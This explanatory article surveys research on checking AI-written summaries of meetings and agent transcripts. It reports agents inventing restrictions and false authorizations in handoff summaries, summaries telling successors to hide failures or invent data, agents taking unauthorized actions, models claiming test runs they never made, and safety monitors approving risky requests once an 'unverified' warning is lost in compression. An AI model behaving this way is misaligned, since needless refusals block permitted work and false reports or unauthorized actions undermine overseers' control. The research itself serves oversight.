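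Whether participants feel represented is still worth measuring when the purpose is to write something they can endorse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", a language model that drafts group statements and revises them to include criticism from the minority. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Their approval is close to the goal because the statement is an offer they can accept or reject. Meeting minutes report what happened, so they can be false even if the participants approve them.

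### Turning a debate into a network of arguments

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* compares the reasoning in a debate with the reasoning in its summary. For each pair of statements, a language model decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. The results form a network in which each proposal has arguments for and against it, and other arguments can support or attack those. The researchers build one network from the debate and another from the summary.

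Every proposal starts with a strength of 0.5, and every argument with 0.2. Two supporters with strengths v₁ and v₂ have a combined strength of

v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂

and the same rule combines attackers. If b is the starting strength, S the combined support and A the combined attack, then:

strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is greater than A

strength = b − b × (A − S), otherwise

A result above 0.5 means net support, and a result below 0.5 means net opposition.

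The paper illustrates the method with a small invented debate and two summaries. This simplified version has one proposal, one supporting argument and two attacking arguments. In the debate, the attacking arguments have a combined strength of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, so the proposal's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.20) = 0.42.

| Text | Arguments for | Arguments against | Strength of the proposal |
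|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Summary A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Summary B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Summary A omits both attacking arguments, so the proposal appears to have net support instead of net opposition. Each remaining argument is genuine, so a claim-by-claim check would find no errors.

The researchers calculate five measures:

- **Relevance** is the share of arguments that connect to at least one proposal.
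- **The pro-con ratio** is the share of a proposal's arguments that favor it.
- **Acceptability consistency** checks whether a proposal that can be defended against its attackers in the debate can also be defended in the summary, and vice versa.
- **Balance consistency** is the share of proposals that stay on the same side of 0.5.
- **Strength accuracy** is the share of proposals whose strength changes by no more than a set amount, here 0.1.

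Summary A fails the last two measures and summary B passes both. The summary like B is also clearly the better one in the paper. According to the paper's text, this summary keeps the debate's pro-con ratios, but the results table gives the first proposal a ratio of 0.25 in the debate and 0.00 in the summary. If the table is right, the summary dropped the only argument for the proposal. It still gets a perfect score for balance because the proposal faces net opposition either way. Since a summary can score well on balance while omitting a minority view completely, a tester should also check the pro-con ratio.

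### What the networks found in real debates

The researchers applied the method to summaries of two European Parliament debates by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. In the first debate, only 26% of the proposals stayed on the same side of 0.5 in Sonnet's summary and 19% in Haiku's. In the second, the figures were 53% and 47%. BERTScore was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all four summaries, so it showed almost none of this.

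One proposal in the second debate called for the EU to continue a program for better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku had kept three supporting statements and reduced the opposition to one critic. One of those statements began "The consensus seemed to be", so the summary's own claim of agreement counted as an argument for the proposal.

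The size of the change may partly reflect how the researchers built the networks. Three supporters with a strength of 0.2 each combine to only 0.49. To bring the proposal to 0.89, they must combine to at least 0.78, so other statements in the summary must be strengthening them. In the debate's network, an argument can support or attack only earlier arguments. The summary's network has no such limit, so statements can support each other in a circle and raise each other's strength. Applying the same rule to both networks would show how much of the change this explains.

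The balance measure also penalizes small changes in the strength of closely contested proposals. Sonnet's change from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a reversal because it crosses 0.5, although it is small enough to pass the test of strength accuracy. Several other proposals in the second debate had a strength of almost exactly 0.5, so even a tiny change can count as a reversal.

Deciding what counts as support or attack is a more basic difficulty. Annotators with expertise in EU politics agreed on 76.6% of the pairs, but Cohen's kappa ranged from only 0.30 to 0.54 across topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the networks, matched the final human labels 68% of the time.

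The networks also don't record who made each argument, so a summary that swaps Ana's and Ben's arguments has the same network as one that attributes them correctly. The method needs to be paired with a second method that keeps the names in order to find misattribution.

### A table of who stands where

A stance table has a row for each speaker and a column for each proposal. Each cell says whether the speaker is for the proposal, against it, conditional (their position depends on something else) or silent. "Silent" means that the person took no position on that proposal, even if they spoke about other things. Here is the table for the constructed meeting, treating Chloe's question to Dev as a request:

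| Speaker | Ship on Friday | Require a passed test before shipping | Dev runs the test by Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | Silent | Silent |
| Ben | Conditional | For | Silent |
| Chloe | Silent | Silent | For |
| Dev | Silent | Silent | Conditional |

A tester fills in a second table using only the summary, then counts the cells that differ from the transcript's table. A position is "changed" if it appears in both tables but differs between them, "added" if it appears only in the summary's table, and "lost" if it appears only in the transcript's.

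| Summary | Changed | Added | Lost | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speaker misattribution | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Merged positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Invented consensus | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Fabricated commitment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Omitted objection | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The invented consensus stands out because "the group agreed" gives a position to everyone, including Chloe and Dev, who had expressed no view on the date or on requiring a test. The only errors in the omitted objection are lost positions, both of them Ben's. Its total alone would not distinguish it from the fabricated commitment, so a tester should report the cells as well as the count. The totals also depend on judgment, since three of them would fall by one if Chloe's question were not counted as a position.

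The table misses one error. In the merged summary, Ben wants to ship on Friday once the test passes, but in the meeting he only objected to shipping before it passed. Both positions count as "conditional". Writing out the condition distinguishes "against unless the test passes" from "for if the test passes".

Adding a row for the outcome of each proposal (agreed, rejected or open) also helps. In the meeting, shipping on Friday remains open. The invented consensus changes this to "agreed", while the merged summary leaves it open and misreports only Ana's and Ben's views. The row also handles committees whose members disagree and then vote together. In a long meeting, each cell should hold the speaker's latest position and the turn it comes from, so that a retraction replaces the original statement.

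### Published measures that come close

Researchers have built similar tables for conversations. In *Finding Common Ground* (2023), Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues annotated phone calls between pairs of friends or relatives. For each statement, they recorded whether each speaker certainly believed it, possibly believed it, certainly disbelieved it or expressed no belief. They also recorded whether each speaker would regard it as shared or rejected. Four annotators reached substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.70. But only about 3% of the belief labels were "no belief", whereas seven of the 12 cells in the table for Ana's meeting are silent. *TRACE* (2025) follows group work in real time and measures the overlap between the statements marked as accepted by software and those marked by human annotators. The software often detected that someone had offered a statement as evidence but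 missed that the group had then accepted it.

In *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023) collected the different stances in a group of tweets about COVID-19 and checked which of them appeared in the summary. Summaries closer in meaning to the tweets did not necessarily cover the range of opinion better. This measure would detect a missing stance, but it doesn't record who held each stance or how many people did, so a sentence in the summary counts the same whether it represents one person or fifty.

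Aghaebe and colleagues use a table to write the summary rather than to check it. Their system records what each film critic thought of aspects such as the plot and the acting, combines the opinions by a fixed rule, and then has a language model write the text. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for showing disagreement. With a small Llama model, the score was 6.4 using the table and 1.2 when the model combined the reviews itself. GPT-5 scored 6.7 without the table, so explicit tables may matter less for strong models.

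Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured how positions change when they pass through a model. (This Liu is not the lead author of *Fast and Faithful*.) One call to a model wrote an argument for a given stance on a proposition, and a second call read the argument and identified the stance. The researchers recorded the results in a grid with five starting stances as rows and five recovered stances as columns. If Tᵢᵢ is the probability of recovering stance i correctly, then:

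stance preservation rate = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5

GPT-5.4's overall score was 0.593 with the default settings. It recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "agree" only 14.7% of the time, mostly because it turned moderate views into strong ones. Asking it to review its work and reason for longer raised the overall score to 0.775.

The same grid could summarize a stance table, with the transcript's labels as rows and the summary's labels as columns. It would show whether a summarizer tends to turn "conditional" into "for" or "silent" into "conditional". The rates don't apply to meetings, because the models wrote the arguments from a label and some arguments were already wrong before the second call. None of these studies compares a stance table for a meeting with one for its summary, so the mismatch count still needs testing on real meetings.

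### Who should fill in the table?

A language model can draft the table, but current evidence suggests people need to check it. Kanganis and Keith asked models whether sentences from the interest-rate meetings favored tighter monetary policy. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was right 61% of the time, compared with 89% for people. In a sample, 65% of the sentences could be understood only by reading earlier ones. A reader needed the previous 19 sentences to interpret "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal".

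Checkers are likely to have the most trouble with people who were silent on an issue. In *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), two automatic labelings of people's views differed in 62% of the cells that one labeling marked neutral, but in only 12% of those it marked for or against. "Neutral" is not quite the same as "silent", but both require the checker to decide that a person did not take a side.

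A tester should not use predictions to fill cells where a participant gave no opinion. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) uses a model to estimate how strongly a participant would agree with a recommendation, based on their earlier statements. That may help people explore a proposal, but using it to check a summary would replace a missing opinion with a guess. Simulating the discussion is no safer, since groups of AI agents overstate agreement when they replay human discussions, according to *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026).

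### When is it legitimate to merge views?

A summary that kept every difference would be nearly as long as the meeting. If six people oppose a date for much the same reason, one sentence serves readers better than six. The stance table could also encourage bad summaries, because a model could avoid mismatches by listing every speaker's position on every minor proposal.

Some systems already have rules for merging. *Speak for Me* (2026), which prepares an AI delegate to take part in meetings, merges points only if they have the same intent, topic and concrete claim, and if merging them doesn't drop a separate action. In *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), one prompt for compiling a group's views allows only near-duplicates to be merged and tells the model not to seek consensus. A prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instead has a model label each opinion as agreeing,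 disagreeing or unclear, then write a single "consensus view" that follows the majority. This is a reasonable way to report the result of a vote, but calling it a consensus hides the fact that some people disagreed.

A simple test is to check whether the merged sentence is true of each person separately. "Ana and Ben want to ship on Friday once a security test passes" fails because it is true of neither person. If Chloe had said she shared Ben's objection, "Ben and Chloe object to shipping until a security test passes" would pass because it would be true of each.

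The sentence should also preserve any difference that would change what the reader does. Suppose Ben opposes shipping on Friday because of security, and Chloe opposes it because the support team is on vacation. "Ben and Chloe oppose shipping on Friday" is true of both and enough for counting votes. But a manager trying to keep the date would need both reasons, since a successful security test would satisfy only Ben.

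*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) notes that, for larger groups, words such as "most" and "a few" let one sentence cover many people. These words are accurate only if the writer counts the right people. If three of twelve participants support a plan and the rest are silent, "everyone who gave an opinion supported it" is true, but "most of the group supported it" is not.

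How much space a summary should give a minority view is a separate choice. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) distinguishes ratio fairness, which gives each group space in proportion to its share of the source, from equal fairness, which gives every group the same amount. Neither suits every meeting, because one engineer's warning about a security flaw may deserve more space than ten colleagues' enthusiasm for the launch.

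Decisions need a different test, which is whether the group followed its own way of deciding, such as a vote or a chair's ruling that the others accepted. A summary can say "The committee approved the budget" after a vote of seven to five, even though five members voted against it. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers agreement among people's own statements from AI that generates a statement for them. If a summarizer spots a compromise that nobody proposed, it can still be useful to include it as a suggestion, such as "Shipping on Friday if the test passes might satisfy both Ana and Ben, but the group did not discuss this."

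## What happens when people and AI agents rely on the notes?

An error in the notes does harm when someone acts on it. A manager may announce a release date that the group never agreed on, or an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may make a change that nobody approved. Even people who attended the meeting may miss such errors, because reading the notes can change what they remember.

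### A misleading summary can change a witness's answer

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with a car accident. Police increasingly use AI to write incident reports, as Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, point out. The experiment had three steps:

1. Participants watched a 25-second animated clip in which a red car hits a pedestrian at an intersection. Some saw a version with a stop sign, others a version with a yield sign.
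2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the clip. It named either the correct sign or the other one. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had.
3. Participants answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two choices. One question asked which sign they had seen.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an analysis of 328 people in which 83.6% of those given an accurate summary chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%. Nearly all participants (96.6%) knew whether the clip took place by day or at night, so they hadn't forgotten all of it. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that the effect was the same whether people thought an AI or a person wrote the summary, and that neither trust in AI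 nor familiarity with it protected them.

The misleading summary may not have caused the whole 39-point gap between the groups. Some participants may never have noticed the sign, so an accurate summary gave them the right answer. Others may have remembered the right sign but deferred to the text. In practice this makes little difference, because someone who defers to the notes will repeat the error as if they had witnessed it.

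The researchers inserted the wrong sign into AI-written summaries, so the experiment shows the effect of a plausible error but not how often such errors occur. They separately had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 left out the collision. Because the models were describing video, this result is weak evidence of how well they summarize transcripts.

The effect could be weaker for a meeting than for the clip, because people at a meeting speak and take on tasks, and they probably remember their own promises better than a road sign they saw for a few seconds. It could also be stronger, because a meeting has hundreds of turns and most are less memorable than a car crash. Asking whether Ben or Chloe objected is also much like asking about the sign, since both answers are plausible and the detail may have seemed minor at the time. Researchers could test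 this by swapping two names in the notes given to half the participants in a meeting, then later asking every participant which person had objected.

Until someone does, testers who ask participants to check a summary should first ask them what they remember of the conversation. If Ana reads that she objected and then confirms it, her confirmation may come from the summary rather than from her memory. A company that has attendees approve the minutes faces the same problem.

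### Notes that grow during a support case

Some notetakers write while the conversation is still going on. Airbnb uses one in customer support, where a case can stretch over calls, chats and emails and pass between several employees. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe how it works:

1. At each new message or call, a language model receives the full history of the case and the notes written so far. The model is a version of Mixtral-8x7B that Airbnb trained for the task.
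2. It adds a bullet point only if there is something new to report.
3. A smaller model removes trivial bullets, such as one recording that the customer said thank you.
4. The employee can correct a bullet. The corrected version goes into the next prompt, so later notes build on it.

Wu and colleagues check separately whether the notes are correct about the customer's problem, the employee's commitments and the employee's other actions. A commitment is a specific thing the employee promises to do after the conversation, such as calling back. This distinction matters to the next employee on the case, because the customer may never get a refund that is falsely recorded as paid, and the company may pay one that is falsely recorded as promised.

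On 1,200 cases, a GPT-4o judge gave the notes an average truthfulness score of 99.6%. When the same model summarized the conversation in chunks, its notes scored 97.6% with 500-word chunks and 96.4% with 200-word chunks. One likely reason is that the progressive system rereads the whole case each time, which provides the context needed to resolve references such as "it" or "that fee". The published scores combine the three questions, so the rate of false commitments is unknown.

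The judge was also too inaccurate to confirm an error rate as low as 0.4%. Wu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with an expert's audit of 522 cases. The published rates are consistent with about 22 untruthful summaries, of which the judge found 16 while wrongly flagging 23 others. Human annotators, whose verdicts were decided by majority over three passes, found about 10 and wrongly flagged 20.

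Still, human annotators rated only 80.1% of the English notes employees wrote themselves as truthful, compared with 91.7% of those from an earlier version of the AI system. After the new system was introduced, employees spent 3% less time on a case overall and up to 9% less on the most complex cases, which involved three or more employees. Part of the saving came from reading less of the original conversation, so in the complex cases, where AI notes save the most time, employees also have fewer chances to notice a mistake in the notes.

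Adding bullets one at a time also causes a problem when someone takes a statement back. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an employee tells a customer about a $100 cancellation fee, then apologizes and confirms a full refund. A summary written at the end can leave out the fee and report just the refund. A system that writes during the conversation may already have recorded the fee, and unless someone edits that bullet, the correction will appear in a later one.

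### Permissions and rules that an agent invents

An AI agent on a long task depends on its notes even more. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When the context is nearly full, the software prompts the model to write a handoff summary, deletes most of the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this automatically, often without anyone reading the summary.

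*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites two OpenAI reports of problems during training. In one, an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. The other describes summaries containing instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries and 0.27% of another's. It reports that better grading during training later reduced the rate.

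In ordinary office and coding tasks, Chu looked for summaries that misstate what the agent is allowed to do. A summary can add a requirement that doesn't exist, such as approval to publish a page (an unsupported restriction), or report permission the agent doesn't have (an unsupported authorization). Both errors resemble the fabricated action items in MeetingProbe.

To identify them without relying on anyone's impression of the conversation, Chu gave every task a permission ledger. It records whether each action on each target is allowed, forbidden, or in need of confirmation from a named person. A log records any approvals, refusals and withdrawals. The procedure was then:

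1. An agent works on the task until it reaches a fixed step or tries to finish, and then writes a handoff summary.
2. A program compares sentences about permission with the ledger, the log, the task's rules and the user's request, and flags possible conflicts.
3. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read each flagged summary separately. The error counts only if both confirm it.

In the main set of new tasks, 13 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B (1.2%) and 26 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b (2.4%) contained confirmed unsupported restrictions. Confirmed unsupported authorizations appeared in 1 Qwen3-8B summary (0.1%) and 14 gpt-oss-20b summaries (1.3%). Both are small open models. Among larger open models, gpt-oss-120b added unsupported restrictions in 1.3% of summaries and unsupported authorizations in 0.2%. The corresponding rates were 1.7% and 0.9% for Qwen3-235B, and 0.3% and zero for Kimi K2.6.

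The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag. The two Claude readers agreed closely with each other, as might be expected of copies of one model. Chu read 60 items from an earlier set without AI help and agreed with the Claude readers only moderately (78%, a kappa of 0.38), mostly because Chu found more errors.

The false authorizations resemble the errors in meeting notes. Of 42 false authorizations on new tasks, 18 came after someone gave approval and then withdrew it, and only five of those summaries mentioned the withdrawal. Another 21 followed a remark by someone with no power to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron is a program that runs tasks on a schedule). An agent can therefore report the words correctly and still be wrong about permission, which depends on who said them and whether they still apply.

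### Whether the next agent acted on the error

To measure the effect of a false sentence, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and ran the next agent four times with each of several versions of the notes. Chu left one version unchanged and replaced the false sentences with neutral filler in another. In a control version, Chu replaced or deleted other sentences instead, to test whether any edit would have the same effect. Chu also tried correcting the false sentences to state the true permissions, and giving the agent the full history without a summary.

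For restrictions, the table shows how often the agent asked for confirmation, and for authorizations, how often it acted without permission.

| Error and set of tasks | Original notes | False sentences removed | Other sentences edited | True permissions stated | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions, first planned test | 85% | 80% | 85% | 29% | 34% |
| Restrictions, follow-up | 78% | 68% | 79% | 17% | 35% |
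| Restrictions, later test | 87% | 79% | 88% | 34% | 29% |
| Authorizations, two replays combined | 20% | 6% | 21% | 9% | 0% |
| Authorizations, later test | 35% | 23% | 25% | 6% | 8% |

Removing a false restriction made little difference. The drop in the first test could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). The drop in the follow-up was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but came mostly from one model, and Chu does not count it as a replication.

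The likely reason is that many of these agents had asked to publish in the wrong place, been refused, and then written that publishing needs approval. Even without that sentence, the next agent didn't know the right place, so it asked anyway. Naming the permitted place stopped most of the requests. It also increased rule violations in some sets, in one case from 8 to 18 of 148 runs, perhaps because agents that no longer stopped to ask had more chances to break a rule.

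There is better evidence that false authorizations changed what agents did. Removing the false sentences reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, while editing other sentences had no such effect. But Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task. In the later test, editing other sentences reduced unauthorized actions almost as much as removing the false ones. The larger models never acted on a false authorization in their original notes, but 11 of their 12 cases came from one kind of task, and gpt-oss-20b seldom acted on that kind either.

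In the main set, gpt-oss-20b wrote a false authorization in 1.3% of handoffs, and the next agent then acted without permission in 11 of 56 runs, or about 20%. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall risk of 0.25%, or one handoff in 400. The tasks were artificial and each included a tempting forbidden action, so this isn't an estimate for real workplaces. At that rate, though, an agent with hundreds of handoffs a day could cause an unauthorized action within a few days.

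An agent can still act on a false statement in a summary when the summary also contains the correct information. Chu planted a false approval in summaries that had no errors, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions at the end reduced this only to 42, while removing the false approval reduced it to 1.

The prompt also caused errors. The agents' standing instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval," and in many cases an agent had guessed that this applied to its action long before it wrote the summary. Chu replaced the sentence with one stating that only the rules or the user's request can create an approval requirement. On new tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before. This fix works only if every requirement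 is written down, which is often not the case in an office.

### When "unverified" disappears

A summary can also make a permission seem more certain than it is. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied notes that reach a safety monitor, a language model that approves or refuses an agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor access to company data, that a monitor should approve only if someone has verified the authorization. Each monitor saw every request with four different notes. The table gives the approval rates for five of the 11 monitors.

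| Monitor | No claim of authorization | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" | "This action is authorized" | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

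Four of these monitors were much more cautious with the warning, but treated the bare claim almost as if someone had verified it. The warning did not change Mistral-7B's behavior. Most of the models are old and small, but the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed the most.

The bare claim leaves out both the word "unverified" and the fact that the claim came from another agent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the warning from the effect of losing the source. Losing the source is the same error as turning Ben's opinion into "The product cannot ship until a security test passes". Hu also used requests from two existing safety benchmarks, where the note kept its source, such as a supervisor, and lost only the warning. Approval of harmful or unsafe requests rose by much less, from 22.5% to 29.8% on one benchmark and from 62.9% to 73.5% on the other. The requests and models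 also differed, so this is only a hint that the source matters.

In 60 ordinary summaries by five models, the warning's meaning was lost 10% to 13% of the time. It was lost far more often when models compressed notes for storage in an agent's memory, from 36% of the time with Mistral-7B to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. Hu then had one model summarize the request, another compress the summary and a third decide whether to approve the request. Approval of the risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

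A better summarizer kept the warning's wording in more notes but did not preserve its effect on the monitors. When Hu replaced the first model, the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept the wording rose from 59% to 98%. The monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests, compared with 0% to 4% when they saw the original note.

One of Hu's examples suggests why. A compressed note describes an action as "authorized and within policy" and then adds, "Verification not available." The warning is still there, but it is a separate remark after a confident statement, and a reader could take it to mean that verification isn't needed. A checker that searches for the word "unverified", or splits the note into claims and finds support for each, would miss the change.

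Warnings can also make models too cautious. With the original warning in place, Qwen2.5-14B refused all 16 of the harmless requests that Hu included for comparison. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims helped some models, made others refuse legitimate requests, and left still others as vulnerable as before. Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that a summarizer cannot rephrase the status.

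### Ten rounds of summarizing

Agents on long tasks may summarize their own summaries many times. Suppose each pass corrupts 2% of the claims that are still correct, independently of one another, and never repairs an error. After n passes, the share of corrupted claims is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each pass were 98% accurate, about 18% of the claims would be wrong after ten passes (1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817). A set of notes with 40 claims would then contain about seven errors.

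Real errors are probably not independent, because some claims are much easier to get wrong than others. Suppose 10% of the claims are ambiguous and each has a 20% chance of corruption in every pass, while the rest are always safe. The first pass still corrupts 2% of all claims, but after ten passes the total is 10% × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 9%, which is about half the total for independent errors. Those errors would be concentrated in the parts of a meeting where readers most need help, such as "I agree with him" or "let's go with that".

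Errors can also occur together. If a model confuses Ana with Ben, it may reverse every position the two of them took. Suppose each pass has a 2% chance of corrupting all 40 claims and otherwise corrupts none. The average share of wrong claims after ten passes is again 18%, but 82% of the sets of notes are perfect and 18% are entirely wrong. With independent errors, hardly any set would be perfect. A tester who reports only the average can't tell these cases apart.

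An error in an agent's memory can also spread to its later answers. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, which handles text and images. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted records were still there, and the agent quoted them in 97% of its wrong answers. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when another record or image supported the right answer. This is a good reason to keep the transcript available after summarizing it.

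An agent that never saw the source may pass on a false claim from another agent. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had 14 models summarize documents with the help of a second agent, which read each document and sent back five sentences. The researchers replaced one main claim in those sentences with a false one. The models repeated the false claim in their final answer 40.1% of the time on average, ranging from 22.5% for Gemma 4-31B to 61.4% for the smaller Gemma 4-12B. When the models answered a question about a long document instead, the average rate was 94.7%.

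Some of this is reasonable, because an agent that can't see a document has to rely on the one that read it. But the false claim also replaced the right answer in 91.9% of cases where a model could answer correctly on its own. Across the study's tests with unreliable tools, models sometimes doubted a result or even stated the correct answer while reasoning, then gave the user the false result without warning. Telling models to verify results reduced the problem. An average faithfulness score would not reveal any of this, because the final answer accurately reports what the second agent wrote.

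### What to measure besides faithfulness

Suppose an AI agent can release the software discussed in the constructed meeting, and company policy requires Ben's approval. The agent reads the summary with the invented consensus: "The group agreed to ship on Friday after a security test, which Dev might have time to run by Thursday." In the meeting, Ben objected to shipping until a test *passes*. The summary reports approval from the group, not from Ben, and omits the requirement that the test pass, so the agent might release the software after a failed test.

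A permission record would show both problems. For each action someone might take because of the notes, a tester fills in one column from the transcript and another from the summary.

| | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Ship on Friday | Ship on Friday |
| Whose approval it reports | Nobody's | The group's |
| Could they approve it? | Only Ben can | The group cannot |
| Status | Open | Agreed |
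| Condition | A security test passes | A security test takes place |
| Certainty that Dev will run the test | He might have time | He might have time |

The status could also be refused, pending or withdrawn, and each entry should cite the conversation turn it comes from, as in a stance table. False permissions can lead to unauthorized actions and false restrictions to needless delays, so the two need separate counts. The certainty row would show where "might" has become "will".

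The record lists errors but not their consequences. A tester can measure the consequences by adapting Chu's method and running the agent repeatedly from the same starting point with three versions of the notes: the original, one with the false sentences corrected, and one with an unrelated sentence changed. If the agent ships in 8 of 20 runs with the original notes, 8 of 20 with the unrelated change and 1 of 20 with the correction, the false sentences are the likely cause. Runs with the full transcript would show how much of the risk comes from using notes at all. The tester should also count needless requests for approval and refusals of permitted actions, because otherwise an agent that never acts would get a perfect score.

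The same comparison works with people. Half of a group reads the faulty notes and half reads corrected ones. Everyone then answers whether they would announce the date, whose approval they would seek, and whether they would find someone else to run the test. A missing "if" could change all three answers, even if a misspelled name might not change any.

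## Do these methods carry over to the transcripts of AI agents under oversight?

People who oversee AI agents need to know what the agents did, but the transcripts are often too long to read. An agent transcript logs the agent's messages, its commands to software tools (tool calls) and the results. Transluce, a research organization that builds software for studying AI systems, says one transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reading 200,000 tokens of English at normal speed would take about ten hours. An evaluation that runs 100 tasks ten times each produces 1,000 transcripts, so overseers often have a language model summarize them.

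### What Docent does with the transcripts

Transluce released a system for this purpose, Docent, in March 2025. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, present it as a way to find broken tasks, unexpected behavior and agents' weaknesses within minutes. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a typical analysis in the current version:

1. A database query selects the transcripts, for example 100 of them.
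2. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why.
3. A further call to a language model receives all 100 answers and groups them by cause.

This is a form of hierarchical summarization. If the model misses an event in step 2, the event can't appear in the final report, because step 3 uses only the answers. Docent's reports cite the agent runs behind each claim, but a step can cite only the items it received directly, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. To check a claim from step 3, a user may have to open the answers and follow their citations to the transcripts.

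Some of Docent's findings have held up well. On InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess hacking risks, it found that the agent lacked software packages it needed. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Docent traced the gap to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older model's.

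The researchers could confirm both findings by rerunning the tasks and counting time-outs, without relying on a summary. These confirmed findings show that Docent can find real problems, but not how often its summaries are wrong or what they leave out. Transluce does not appear to have published a comparison of Docent's summaries with human readings of the full transcripts.

When NIST, the US standards agency, used language models to look for cheating in agent transcripts, the models had trouble working out whether an agent had completed its task, and they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating. They became more reliable when NIST told them the outcome, supplied the intended solution and gave examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. A summarizer may need the same help, since the transcript alone may not show what the agent was supposed to do.

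### How agent transcripts differ from meetings

Agent transcripts avoid one major source of misattribution because software records which agent produced each message, so nobody has to separate voices or guess names. But Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that these labels disappear when someone pastes the agents' work into an email or a report. They argue that working out who said what comes before any question of blame.

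Tool results also provide a record that doesn't depend on what the agents say. If Dev tells a meeting that he ran the security test, the transcript contains only his word, but if an agent says so, a checker can look for the tool call and its result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested this kind of record by rerunning the simulations in agents' logs and comparing the final result with the stored one in 5,009 runs. The two were identical in 4,971, and the rest differed only in the order of their lines. Many actions can't be repeated like this, since a web search may return different pages a week later and repeating a payment would send the money again.

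The record of an agent's actions matters because agents sometimes report actions they never took. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* mentions an investigation of this tendency in OpenAI's o3 model. The summary "The agent ran the tests" is faithful only if the log contains a test run. If the log contains only the agent's message claiming a test run, a faithful summary would be "The agent said it had run the tests." Ramnath and colleagues made the same distinction for an assistant that claims to be looking up a recipe, but their summarizer could not check whether the assistant was doing so.

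An agent may take an action without achieving the intended result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one model submitted work in all of its trials, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. A log can also be incomplete, for instance if the software crashes after an action takes effect but before recording the result, so a missing result is weaker evidence of failure than a recorded failure.

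Agents that work together often repeat one another. Suppose a research agent finds a price, a planning agent passes it on and a writing agent puts it in a report. All three messages contain the price, so a claim-by-claim check could find support for crediting any of the three agents. To test the claim "the planner found the price", a checker has to look for the earliest source, not just a matching sentence under the planner's name.

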